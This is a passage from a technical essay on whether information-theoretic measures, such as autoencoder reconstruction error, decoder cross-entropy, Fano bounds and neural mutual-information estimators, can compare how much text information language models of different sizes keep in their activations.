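Gao and colleagues suggest that a model with broad capabilities needs many features to represent its state. They don't claim that larger models' activations contain more information about the text. The features may be computed from the text, such as each word's grammatical role and several predictions of what comes next. Each result could occupy a new direction without adding any information about the input.

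An activation can also be harder to approximate because of how a model arranges the same information. Suppose four inputs are equally likely. One model gives them activations of length 1, 2, 3 and 4 along a single direction, and another gives them activations in four perpendicular directions. A dictionary with one direction reproduces the first model's activations perfectly but not the second's, even though both sets of activations identify the input and so carry 2 bits about it. The errors differ because squared error measures distance, not information. Width can have a similar effect, because if the variation is spread evenly, 32 directions cover a smaller share of it in a wider vector.

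Some of what the autoencoders miss evidently helps the model predict the next token. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million directions, GPT-4's next-token loss rose to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. This doesn't show how much of the input the missing part contains. Gao and colleagues also suggest that some of the error that remains even with the largest dictionaries may come from unstructured noise in the activations.

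Later comparisons across model sizes seem to be rare, and one had the opposite result. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) examined existing autoencoders for Pythia 70M, GPT-2 Small and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and found lower errors for the larger models. But the share of active directions also rose with model size, from 0.00026% for Pythia to 0.03% for Gemma, and the paper attributes the lower errors to that difference. Gao and colleagues held the number of active directions fixed, so their comparison is more informative.

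## When a reconstruction loss measures conditional entropy

When a decoder recovers text instead of the activation, its cross-entropy loss is more closely related to information than a squared error is. The loss equals the conditional entropy H(X|Z) plus a term that depends on how good the decoder is. Nobody can measure that term directly, and in an ordinary language model it may account for the entire loss.

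### The loss and the KL gap

Let p(x|z) be the true probability of the text x given the activation z, and let q(x|z) be the probability that the decoder assigns to that text. The loss is the average of −log q(x|z), which splits into two parts:

$$-\log q(x|z) = -\log p(x|z) + \log\frac{p(x|z)}{q(x|z)}.$$

Averaging over all texts and their activations gives

$$\text{loss} = H(X|Z) + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x|z)\,\|\,q(x|z)\big)}_{\text{KL gap}}.$$

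The KL gap is never negative, and it is zero only if the decoder's probabilities are correct for every activation that can occur. Suppose an activation leaves inputs A and B equally likely, so that 1 bit of uncertainty remains. A decoder that gives A a probability of 3/4 and B a probability of 1/4 has an average loss of 1.21 bits. Someone who saw only this loss could not tell that 0.21 bits of it came from the decoder's incorrect probabilities.

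Treating the loss as H(X|Z) therefore assumes an optimal decoder. The decoder must be flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, and it must learn them from enough training data. The loss must also come from held-out text, because a decoder that memorises its training passages can have a loss on them below H(X|Z) for the source as a whole. The held-out text should resemble the training text. Wang and colleagues trained their decoders on encyclopedia entries and tested them on news, reviews, questions and ChatGPT's answers. Their loss is still an upper bound on H(X|Z) for the new text, but the change of source probably widens the gap between the two.

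One of Badger's controls shows that the KL gap can be sizeable even when the vectors come from an encoder trained to make them decodable. He trained a masked-mixer autoencoder on 512-token passages, and its own decoder reached a loss of 0.292 nats per token. A new decoder trained on the frozen encoder's vectors reached 0.435. Both losses are upper bounds on the same conditional entropy, so the KL gap accounts for at least 0.143 nats per token of the new decoder's loss, or about 106 bits per passage.

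### Predicting each token separately

A decoder also has to model the tokens jointly. The chain rule of entropy breaks the uncertainty about a text of n tokens into the uncertainty about each token once the earlier ones are known:

$$H(X|Z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(x_i\,|\,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},Z) \;\leq\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(x_i\,|\,Z).$$

The inequality holds because knowing the earlier tokens can't increase the average uncertainty about the next one. If a decoder predicts the tokens in order and is given the correct earlier ones during the test, its loss can reach the left-hand side. The loss of a decoder that predicts each token without being given any of the others can at best reach the right-hand side.

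A decoder that predicts each position separately can have a loss far above the conditional entropy. Suppose a vector leaves two 512-token passages equally likely, and the passages differ at every position. The remaining uncertainty is 1 bit. A decoder that predicts each token from the vector and the earlier tokens has a loss of 1 bit on the first token and none on the other 511, because the first token identifies the passage. A decoder that predicts each position separately has a loss of 1 bit per token, or 512 bits in total.

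Badger's decoder predicts positions separately, which makes its loss a very loose upper bound on H(X|Z). For his small transformer trained on next-token prediction, the decoder's loss was 6.214 nats per token. One of his memory models, which predicts each token from the earlier ones, had an entropy ratio of 0.684 on similar text with the same vocabulary, or a loss of about 2.9 nats per token. That loss is an upper bound on H(X) per token, and H(X|Z) cannot exceed H(X), so next-token prediction without the vector gives a far tighter bound on H(X|Z) than the decoder does.

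His transformer autoencoder has the same problem. With a new decoder, its loss was 2.935 nats per token, no better than the memory model's next-token loss, although the decoder placed a third of the tokens correctly. (The entropy ratio he lists beside this loss, 0.624, corresponds to a loss of 3.40, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.) These losses can still show how well separate-token decoders recover tokens from different vectors, but they provide almost no information about conditional entropy.

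### Subtracting a loss from an estimated entropy

If H(X) were known, a loss would give a guaranteed minimum for the mutual information, because

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X|Z) \geq H(X) - \text{loss}.$$

But nobody knows the entropy of real text. The usual estimate is the loss of a good language model, which has a KL gap of its own. Subtracting the decoder's loss from the language model's loss therefore gives

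$$I(X;Z) + \text{language model's gap} - \text{decoder's gap},$$

and this can be too high or too low. Take a source with a true entropy of 100 bits per passage and an activation that leaves 90 bits of uncertainty, so that it carries 10. If the language model's loss is 130 bits and the decoder's is 95, the subtraction gives 35 bits. If the losses are 105 and 104, it gives 1 bit.

Comparing two language models on the same text avoids part of this problem, because H(X) cancels. Let Z_S be the activation of a small model and Z_L that of a large one. If both decoders model the text in the same units, then

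$$\text{loss}_S - \text{loss}_L = \big[I(X;Z_L) - I(X;Z_S)\big] + \big[\text{gap}_S - \text{gap}_L\big].$$

The difference in loss now equals the difference in information unless the two KL gaps differ. There's no reason to expect the gaps to be equal, because the two models have different widths and arrange their activations differently, and one arrangement may be easier for a decoder to learn.

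### Equal losses in injective models

The injectivity theorem implies that a standard transformer at full precision gives every text its own activation. H(X|Z) is then zero, and the whole loss is KL gap. When this holds for both models, the first bracket in the equation above is also zero, because both models' activations carry all of H(X). The difference in loss then reflects only how hard each model's activations are for the decoder to read.

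Morris and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that their 60-million-parameter decoder recovered prompts equally well from all of them. If the models are injective, they are guaranteed to carry the same amount of information about the prompts, so this result is not evidence that they do. It shows only that the prompts are about equally hard for this decoder to recover from each model.

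A loss close to zero means that both the conditional entropy and the KL gap are small. Badger's mixer autoencoder for 256-token passages had a loss of about 0.01 nats per token, so its vectors leave at most about 4 bits of uncertainty about a whole passage, whatever the KL gap. A low loss can therefore prove that a vector identifies its text, but a high loss is inconclusive because it could come from the KL gap.

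If rounding or noise made the activations of many ordinary texts indistinguishable, part of a high loss would reflect lost information. The loss alone can't show how large this part is, and more training provides only weak evidence. Badger reports that the loss levelled off and fell only slightly with more samples. A plateau could mean that the decoder has reached H(X|Z), or just as well that this kind of decoder, trained this way, has stopped improving.

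### Usable information

If a loss mostly measures how hard an activation is for a certain kind of decoder to read, one solution is to make that the definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues did so in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They fix a class of decoders V and compare the lowest expected loss that any decoder in the class can achieve with the activation and without it:

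$$I_V(Z \to X) = H_V(X) - H_V(X|Z).$$

Here H_V(X) is the lowest loss that decoders in V can reach without the activation, and H_V(X|Z) is the lowest they can reach with it. The difference between the two is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible decoder. If V is narrower, the difference is the information that decoders in V can use.

In the earlier example, where a linear classifier can't predict whether two binary components are equal, its lowest loss is 1 bit with or without the activation. The usable information is therefore zero, although the mutual information is 1 bit. Adding the product of the components to the activation lets the loss fall to zero and raises the usable information to 1 bit.

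In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing found a similar effect in real text. They used a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another copy reconstructs the activation from the description. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether Qwen3-8B could identify a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. They gave the model either the document or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that document. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, the model answered more accurately from the descriptions.

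By the data processing inequality, descriptions computed from a document can't carry more information about its author than the document does. They can only make that information easier for Qwen3-8B to use. Accuracy also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both worked from the documents.

Pimentel and colleagues, who argue for using the strongest available decoder, would object to this restriction. But if small and large models are both injective, the mutual information they want to estimate is the same for both, and a perfect decoder would only confirm that. A fixed class of decoders can reveal a difference between model sizes, but the answer then depends on the class.

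Keeping the class of decoders fixed across model sizes is difficult. A linear decoder that maps an activation to a vocabulary needs eight times as many weights if the activation is eight times as wide. Reducing all activations to a common width first would keep the number of weights equal, but could discard the extra information in the wider ones. Either choice can bias the comparison, so a careful study would probably report both.

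*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, 2020) also measures how much effort the decoder needs to learn. In one version of the method, a sender transmits labels to a receiver who already has the activations. The sender transmits the first block of labels without using a decoder. Both sides then train the same decoder on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and they repeat this until all the labels have arrived. The total number of bits sent is the description length.

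Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and decoders for two models both end up making no errors. If one decoder learns the rule after about 100 labels and the other after about 900, transmitting the labels takes roughly 100 bits with the first and 900 with the second. The final losses are the same, but the description lengths differ ninefold. Description length would suit a comparison of model sizes, because an injective model's activations always contain the text and may differ mainly in how many examples a decoder needs to recover it.

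### Badger's entropy ratios as losses

Badger intends his entropy ratio to make models with different tokenizers comparable, but it can hide which vectors were easier to read. The table converts the ratios for 512-token passages of web text back into losses in nats per token, using the standard vocabulary sizes of the three finished models. A uniform guess has a loss equal to the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size.

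| Model | Vocabulary | Loss of a uniform guess | Entropy ratio | Decoder's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small next-token transformer | about 8,000 | 9.03 | 0.31 | 6.2 |
| BERT large | 30,522 | 10.33 | 0.376 | 6.4 |
| Llama 1b | 128,256 | 11.76 | 0.419 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 3 0.6b | 151,936 | 11.93 | 0.402 | 7.1 |

BERT has the lowest ratio of the three finished models, which ranks it last, but it also has the lowest loss, which ranks it first. The small transformer has the worst ratio in the table but the best loss. Badger describes the finished models as modestly better than his small ones on this ratio, but the finished models' decoders had higher losses.

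The ratio rises with vocabulary size even when nothing else changes. Adding unused tokens to BERT's vocabulary until it matched Qwen's in size could leave the text, the activations and the decoder's loss unchanged. But the uniform guess would be worse, so BERT's ratio would rise from 0.376 to 0.46, above the ratio of either other finished model.

Losses per token aren't a fair comparison either, because tokens from a larger vocabulary usually cover more text, and a longer token is harder to guess. Dividing by the number of bytes that a token covers corrects for this:

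$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss in nats per token}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes per token}}.$$

At 3.92 bytes per token, the small transformer's loss is about 2.29 bits per byte. To do equally well, BERT's tokens would have to cover 4.1 bytes on average, Llama's 4.3 and Qwen's 4.5. All three values are plausible for English web text, so a modest change in the average token length could put any of these models ahead of the small transformer or behind it. (The common version of BERT also converts text to lower case, which leaves its decoder slightly less to recover.)

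Even in bits per byte, the loss depends on both the information in the activation and how well the decoder can predict text without it. The missing figure is H_V(X), the loss of the same kind of decoder when given no activation. Subtracting the loss with the activation from H_V(X), then dividing by the number of bytes, would give the usable information per byte.

An untrained model is a poor substitute for such a control. Badger's decoders were equally accurate on an untrained transformer and an untrained mixer, but their losses were 6.643 and 5.937 nats per token, a difference of about 520 bits per passage. Two decoders that had learned only the token frequencies would have had the same loss. Either the untrained mixer's wider vectors helped its decoder adjust the probabilities, or the transformer's decoder hadn't learned the frequencies properly. If it hadn't, some of the 0.43 nats per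 token that the transformer gained from next-token training may reflect an easier start for the decoder rather than more information about the text in the vector.

Badger did use a suitable control for his memory models, replacing the vectors with tensors of ones. This control gives better support than a comparison of entropy ratios would for his conclusion that next-token training alone does little to help copying.

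### A bound that assumes equally common tokens

Wang and colleagues turn the accuracy of token recovery into bits by using Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain a token can be if someone can often guess it. If a decoder recovers a token t from an activation E with probability P, then

$$H(t|E) \leq H_b(P) + (1-P)\log_2(|\mathcal V|-1),$$

where |𝒱| is the size of the vocabulary and H_b(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. They then assume that all tokens are equally common, so that H(t) is log₂|𝒱|. Subtracting gives, for a large vocabulary,

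$$I(t;E) \geq P\log_2(|\mathcal V|-1) - H_b(P).$$

The bound can fail for real text, where some tokens are much more common than others. Suppose the most frequent of 50,000 tokens makes up 5% of a text, and every activation is the same vector, so the activations carry no information. A decoder that always guesses the most frequent token is right 5% of the time. The formula gives 0.05 × 15.61 − 0.29, or 0.49 bits, but the true value is 0.

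The error can be larger at high accuracy. If token frequencies give an entropy of 10 bits, no activation can carry more than 10 bits about a token. At an accuracy of 80%, the formula nevertheless "proves" 11.8 bits. Using the actual entropy in place of log₂|𝒱| repairs the bound:

$$I(t;E) \geq H(t) - H_b(P) - (1-P)\log_2(|\mathcal V|-1).$$

This gives 6.2 bits at 80% accuracy and a negative number at 5%, which correctly means that nothing follows from such a low accuracy.

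Wang and colleagues also prove a bound for whole sentences, based on the same inequality as the argument about predicting tokens separately. It adds up the information about the individual tokens and subtracts the amount by which their separate entropies exceed the entropy of the sentence. If the same entropies H(t) go into both theorems, they cancel, and the assumption about equal frequencies is no longer needed:

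$$I(S;E) \geq H(S) - n\big[H_b(P) + (1-P)\log_2(|\mathcal V|-1)\big],$$

where S is a sentence of n tokens and P the average accuracy. This bound is sound but demanding. If sentences have an entropy of 4 bits per token, an accuracy of 80% guarantees less than 0.2 bits per token, and 90% guarantees about 2. It also needs the true value of H(S), for which there is again only an upper bound.

The flawed token bound rises with accuracy, so it ranks models with the same vocabulary in the same order as accuracy does. It adds nothing to that ranking, and its values in bits mean little. It can mislead in comparisons between model families, whose vocabulary sizes can differ, because at 80% accuracy, doubling the vocabulary adds 0.8 bits even if the activations don't change. The accuracies themselves are reasonable to compare, since they describe what a linear decoder could use.

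### Squared error and the Gaussian assumption

Methods that reconstruct the activation instead of the text often report the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the normalised squared error that Gao and colleagues used. Converting this share into bits requires assuming how the activations are distributed.

For a component with a Gaussian distribution and variance σ², any description that allows a reconstruction with average squared error D must carry at least

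$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}$$

bits. If a method explains 75% of the variance, D is a quarter of σ² and the result is 1 bit. If all the components of an activation are independent and have the same variance, the description must then carry 1 bit per dimension, which is 4,096 bits for a width of 4,096.

Explaining 75% of the variance in a set of activations requires at most 1 bit per dimension, which is what independent Gaussian components with equal variances need. Other distributions with the same total variance may need far fewer bits. For example, two independent Gaussian components with variances of 9 and 1 need only 1.3 bits in total, all used to describe the larger component, compared with 2 bits if the variances are equal. Activations that take only a few distinct values may need very few bits even for a perfect reconstruction.

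Results for Qwen3.6-27B rule out the Gaussian figure of 1 bit per dimension. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used a natural language autoencoder for this model as a baseline in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*. It explained about 75% of the variance in held-out activations, which have 5,120 dimensions. Its descriptions had at most 256 tokens, so at 1 bit per dimension, each token would have to carry at least 20 bits. A random choice from a vocabulary of 250,000 items carries only about 18. If the descriptions carry about 4 bits per token, as ordinary prose might, then they explain three-quarters of the variance with about 1,000 bits, or 0.2 bits per dimension.

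The assumption seems to fail even before training. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70m and on an untrained copy. It estimates that the autoencoders could explain at most 6.35% of the variance in the untrained copy's activations if those activations were Gaussian. They explained about as much as in the trained model, where most scores were between 80% and 90%, so the share of variance explained couldn't distinguish the trained model from the untrained one.

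A reconstruction can also score highly while omitting information. Suppose four equally likely inputs have the activations (10, 0.1), (10, −0.1), (−10, 0.1) and (−10, −0.1). A method that reconstructs only the first component explains 99.99% of the variance but conveys only 1 of the 2 bits. The identity of a word far back in the text may likewise be present in the last-token state but contribute almost nothing to its variance.

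Equal shares of variance at two widths therefore don't imply equal information. Under the Gaussian assumption, a 75% share corresponds to eight times as many bits at a width of 8,192 as at 1,024. But if the wider model only spreads the same few distinctions over more components, a 75% share corresponds to the same number of bits at both widths.

Researchers also use different baselines for the share. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports the share of the activations' squared length that a sparse autoencoder recovers, without subtracting the average activation. If the average accounts for 40% of the squared length, a score of 0.85 by that definition is 0.75 by the usual one. The paper also leaves out tokens with unusually long activations. This changes the scores by less than 0.03 for every model except Qwen3-8B, where these tokens had caused most of the error. The model card *nanoNLA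 gemma4 rl* mentions two baselines for a natural language autoencoder and uses the stricter one. The autoencoder's score by that baseline levels off at 51% to 55%.

### Texts with matching activations

De Schamphelaere and colleagues used the natural language autoencoder only as a baseline. Their own method, activation inversion, looks for a text that produces a given activation. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write text from a layer 42 activation, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for how closely the new text's activations pointed in the same direction as the original. Anyone can check the result by running the new text through the original model.

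On 486 held-out activations, a single generated text reached an average cosine similarity of 0.76 after subtracting the mean activation. The best of 64 attempts reached 0.85. The squared cosine is roughly the share of variance the new activation explains once rescaled to the right length, so these results correspond to about 58% and 72%. They aren't directly comparable with the autoencoder's 75%, because the autoencoder uses a trained network to turn a description into an activation, while here the text must produce the activation in the original model.

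A good match doesn't mean the method recovered the original text. One source sentence describes letters that stopped coming after a telegram, and a drawer that used to hold a man's photograph. The generated text also mentions letters and a drawer, but it is worded differently and says outright that the man didn't return from the war. Texts that share a theme but not wording can therefore have similar activations, at least in direction. An observer who could read activations only this coarsely would be unsure which text the model had seen, even if the exact activations differ.

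The comparison with corpus search gives another estimate of how many bits a reconstruction needs. The search returned the closest match among about 10 million activations from web text, with an average cosine of 0.57, or about a third of the variance. Someone with the same corpus would need only 23 bits to identify the match. Under the Gaussian assumption with equal variances, explaining a third of the variance at this width would take about 1,460 bits. The broad direction of an activation evidently takes very few bits to convey, and the rest of its information must lie in finer detail.

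### Natural language autoencoders at different sizes

De Schamphelaere and colleagues studied one model, so their results can't show an effect of size. Natural language autoencoders exist for several sizes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that theirs explain 60% to 80% of the variance, in open models and in three Claude models. Scores for individual open models appear on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site where the account kitft released the autoencoders, and on its mirrors. The scores are 0.752 for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters (kitft, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*), 0.763 for Gemma 3 with 27 billion (kitft, *nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av*), and 0.80 for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion (*Llama 3.3 70B NLA L53 av*). All three come from the autoencoders' training data and from layers roughly two-thirds of the way through the networks.

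The scores rise slightly with model size, but the increase is too small to interpret. For the same Gemma model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a score of 0.71 in their paper, about 0.05 lower than the score on the model card. This discrepancy is as large as the difference between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models. They also found that the score keeps rising with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so longer training could produce the same increase.

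Both halves of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the model under study, so the 70-billion-parameter model gets a far more capable describer and reconstructor than the 7-billion-parameter one. The score could therefore rise clearly because larger models are better at describing activations, even if the activations hold no more information about the text.

Better reconstruction doesn't always add content to the descriptions either. Bazzani and Mossing trained 12 autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tested the descriptions throughout training. Scores on all the tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's historical period and mentioned plausible methods for mathematics problems less often, while the reconstruction reward kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that these details contributed little to reconstructing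 the activation, so training replaced them with others that contributed more.

Comparing models within one family would remove some of these difficulties. *NLA Models*, a collection by kitft, includes autoencoders for Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters. Someone could train both autoencoders for the same number of steps on the same text, then have one fixed reader answer questions about the text from their descriptions. The reader's improvement in accuracy over answering without a description would measure information it can use, which a share of variance doesn't measure.

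## Whether mutual information estimates can be compared across model sizes

A researcher could try to estimate I(X;Z) directly from a sample of texts and their activations, without a decoder. For the toy inputs A, B, C and D, this only requires counting how often each input occurs with each activation. Counting fails for real text because nearly every long passage occurs once, with an activation that also occurs once, so the counts are almost useless for estimating probabilities. Estimators therefore have to treat nearby activations as similar, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, the result depends heavily on the definition of "nearby". Width usually grows with model size, so an estimator that is sensitive to width can give different results for two models that carry the same information.

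### Binning and nearest neighbours

Binning divides the range of each component into m intervals, which cuts the space into cells, and treats all activations in the same cell as identical. If n_c of the N texts in a sample fall into cell c, the estimate is

$$\hat I = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\log_2\frac{n_c}{N}.$$

This is the entropy of the cells. It equals their mutual information with the text because the text determines the activation, which determines the cell.

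If the cells are so small that each of 10,000 texts falls in its own cell, the estimate is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, for every model, and doubling the sample adds 1 bit. This happens with wide activations even when the intervals are very coarse, since two intervals per component give 2⁷⁶⁸ cells at GPT-2 Small's width of 768. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) reports the same effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With two intervals per component and 10,000 images, the estimate was about 9.21 nats, the natural logarithm of 10,000, at every layer and throughout training.

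Computing the intervals for a large model also takes a lot of memory. Conklin and colleagues point out that the usual procedure needs a separate entry for every interval of every component. OLMo2 32B has 64 layers and a width of 5,120, so a single 512-token text would need more than 8 billion entries at 50 intervals per component.

Nearest-neighbour methods avoid fixed cells. They measure the distance ζ_i from each activation to the closest other activation in the sample, and infer a high entropy if these distances are large. The formula that Kozachenko and Leonenko published in 1987, as *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) gives it, is

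$$\hat H(Z) = \frac{d}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\zeta_i + C(N,d),$$

where d is the width and C depends only on N and d.

The formula estimates the entropy of a smooth density, and that entropy depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all activations by ten adds d × log₂ 10 bits to the estimate, or about 2,550 bits at a width of 768 and 13,600 at a width of 4,096, even though the activations carry the same information. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger's 2004 version for mutual information is less sensitive to scale, but it also needs a distance between inputs, and texts have no obvious one.

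High dimensions make mutual information harder to estimate, even when the data are simple. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, compared the 2004 nearest-neighbour method with their own on Gaussian variables. Both were almost exactly right when each variable was a single number, but the nearest-neighbour estimates were clearly worse with 20 dimensions. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) still rates nearest-neighbour methods best for small samples with few dimensions and little mutual information, but finds that they fail on raw high-dimensional data, which would include the activations of any current language model.

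### Scoring matched and mismatched pairs

Belghazi and colleagues' method, called MINE, trains a network T to score pairs of inputs and activations. In a matched pair, the activation comes from that input, and in a mismatched pair, it comes from a different input drawn at random. For any scoring function T,

$$I(X;Z) \geq \mathbb{E}_{p(x,z)}[T(x,z)] - \ln\mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(z)}\big[e^{T(x,z)}\big].$$

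The first average is over matched pairs and the second is over independently drawn ones. Training adjusts T to maximize the right-hand side, which equals the left-hand side for the best possible T.

The exponential in the second average causes the difficulty. For the estimate to reach 60 bits, T must give matched pairs scores of around 42 nats, which the exponential turns into about 10¹⁸. Only about one in 10¹⁸ independent draws produces such a pair, but these rare pairs make up most of the second average. No realistic sample contains one, so the network can keep raising the scores of the matched pairs in its sample without any visible penalty.

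McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, work out how much an estimate has to allow for this. Suppose T gives a score of F to all matched pairs in the sample and 0 to all mismatched ones, so that the formula returns F. An event with a probability of 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of not appearing in N samples. If a pair that scores F were such an event, it would add e^F/N to the true average. A careful estimate can therefore be no higher than

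$$F - \ln\frac{e^F}{N} = \ln N.$$

Belghazi and colleagues claimed to have proved that the number of samples MINE needs grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to a misapplied inequality and found that the number grows exponentially with the range of the scores. A variant called SMILE limits the scores before taking the exponential. According to *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025), this makes the estimates more stable but also distorts the average of the exponentials.

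InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced, replaces the second average with a multiple-choice test. The scoring network receives an activation and K candidate texts, one of which produced it. With T as the score again, the estimate is

$$\hat I_{\text{InfoNCE}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log_2\frac{e^{T(x_i,z_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{T(x_j,z_i)}}.$$

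The sum in the denominator includes the numerator, so the fraction can't exceed K and the estimate can't exceed log₂ K. With 4,096 candidates, the ceiling is 12 bits. If we assume 3 bits per token, a 20-token sentence has 60 bits of entropy. Suppose noise left one model's activations with 20 bits about such sentences and another's with all 60. A good scoring network would pick the right candidate almost every time for both models, so both would score about 12 bits. Someone who saw only these scores could conclude that mutual information doesn't change with size. To measure all 60 bits, the test would need at least 2⁶⁰ candidates, which is more than a billion billion.

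McAllester and Stratos compared several methods on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, whose true mutual information they could calculate. They gave each method 128 pairs per training step, so InfoNCE estimates could not exceed 4.85 nats. The table shows three sets of estimates in nats.

| True value | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
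| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The researchers tuned the settings of each method to bring its estimate as close as possible to the true value, which nobody could do with real activations. MINE went above the InfoNCE ceiling but was still far too low, and McAllester and Stratos describe it as highly unstable when the mutual information is large. (The last column uses their own method, which subtracts one cross-entropy loss from another. It also had the advantage here of assuming Gaussian variables, which was correct.)

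InfoNCE's estimate was too low even in the first row, where the true value was below InfoNCE's ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE isn't a valid estimator of mutual information, and they propose a modification that gives more accurate estimates. So even scores below the ceiling wouldn't establish which model size encodes more information, because one model's activations may just be harder for the scoring network to match.

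### A limit on guaranteed estimates

These failures share a cause that no better estimator can remove. McAllester and Stratos consider any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the source of the data. They prove that for N of at least 50, the bound will be no higher than

$$2\ln N + 5$$

nats, with a probability of at least 96%. For 10,000 samples, ln N is 9.2 and the limit is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits. A 20-token sentence at 3 bits per token already has more than that.

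The proof relies on how rarely texts repeat in a sample. If 10,000 sampled texts are all different, they could come from a source with astronomically many possible texts. They could also come from one with 7 billion equally likely texts, which would produce 10,000 different ones more than 99% of the time. This smaller source has an entropy of 32.7 bits. Since the sample can't rule it out, a method that has to be right for every source can't show that the entropy is much higher than 32.7 bits. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the input, so the same limit applies to it.

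The theorem limits what can be guaranteed about an estimate, so a particular estimate may still be accurate. It also covers only methods that assume nothing about the distribution. It would not apply if the variables were known to be Gaussian, and it might not apply if the dependence between them were known to involve only a few underlying quantities. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* finds that neural estimators can be reliable in the second case. That assumption may suit a question such as how much an activation reveals about a text's topic or sentiment, but it seems a poor one for the exact wording, where every token can vary.

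Some earlier research assumed that the source has fewer possible values than the number of samples, N. This makes estimation easier, but it also means the entropy is below ln N, so the assumption doesn't help with estimating larger entropies.

The most practical way around the limit is probably to use inputs whose entropy is known. If each input is 20 words drawn at random from a list of 1,000, its entropy is about 199 bits. A decoder with a held-out loss of 50 bits per input would then show that the activations carry at least 149 bits, apart from a small sampling error. This method works for activations of any width and doesn't require an estimate of the entropy of English. Its weakness is that a model may process random words quite differently from ordinary prose.

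For ordinary text, McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating mutual information by subtracting the loss of a model that has seen the related variable from the loss of one that hasn't. This is the same subtraction as with a decoder and a language model, and it has the same weakness. For pairs of related news articles, they estimated 120 bits, well above what a guaranteed bound could have shown with their roughly 68,000 training pairs. For randomly shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero, they estimated −2.4 bits. The method seems to be off by only a few bits in that case, but this doesn't show how accurate the 120-bit estimate is.

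### The dispute over compression in small networks

Estimates can be misleading even when a network is small and researchers know the exact distribution of its inputs, as an argument over the information bottleneck showed. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small network to sort 4,096 equally likely patterns into two classes. (Conklin and colleagues describe the inputs as images of digits, but each was a pattern of 12 values.) They divided the range of each activation component into 30 intervals and calculated the mutual information between the input patterns and the binned activations. It rose early in training and then fell, which they took as evidence of a compression phase.

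Saxe and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2018 and disputed how general the result was. They attributed the fall to the network's activation function, tanh, which flattens towards −1 and 1. As the weights grow, more activations land in the outermost intervals, so the binned estimate falls. Functions that don't flatten at both ends, such as ReLU, didn't produce this fall in their networks.

But the choice of intervals affected that finding too. ReLU's output has no upper limit, so a researcher has to decide how far the intervals should extend and whether they should grow with the activations. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) set the interval boundaries based on the values each layer produced. A ReLU network showed clearly more compression with these adaptive intervals than with fixed ones.

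Goldfeld and colleagues argued that neither side had been measuring changes in mutual information. A network with fixed weights, no noise and a one-to-one nonlinear function such as tanh almost surely gives different inputs different activations. The mutual information is then always equal to the entropy of the input, which is 12 bits for 4,096 equally likely inputs. If the inputs vary continuously, it is infinite. Goldfeld and colleagues' binned estimates for this network converged to 12 bits as they made the bins smaller. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists Saxe and colleagues among several groups that recognised the same problem, and *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of this research, calls the estimation "problematic, if not futile".

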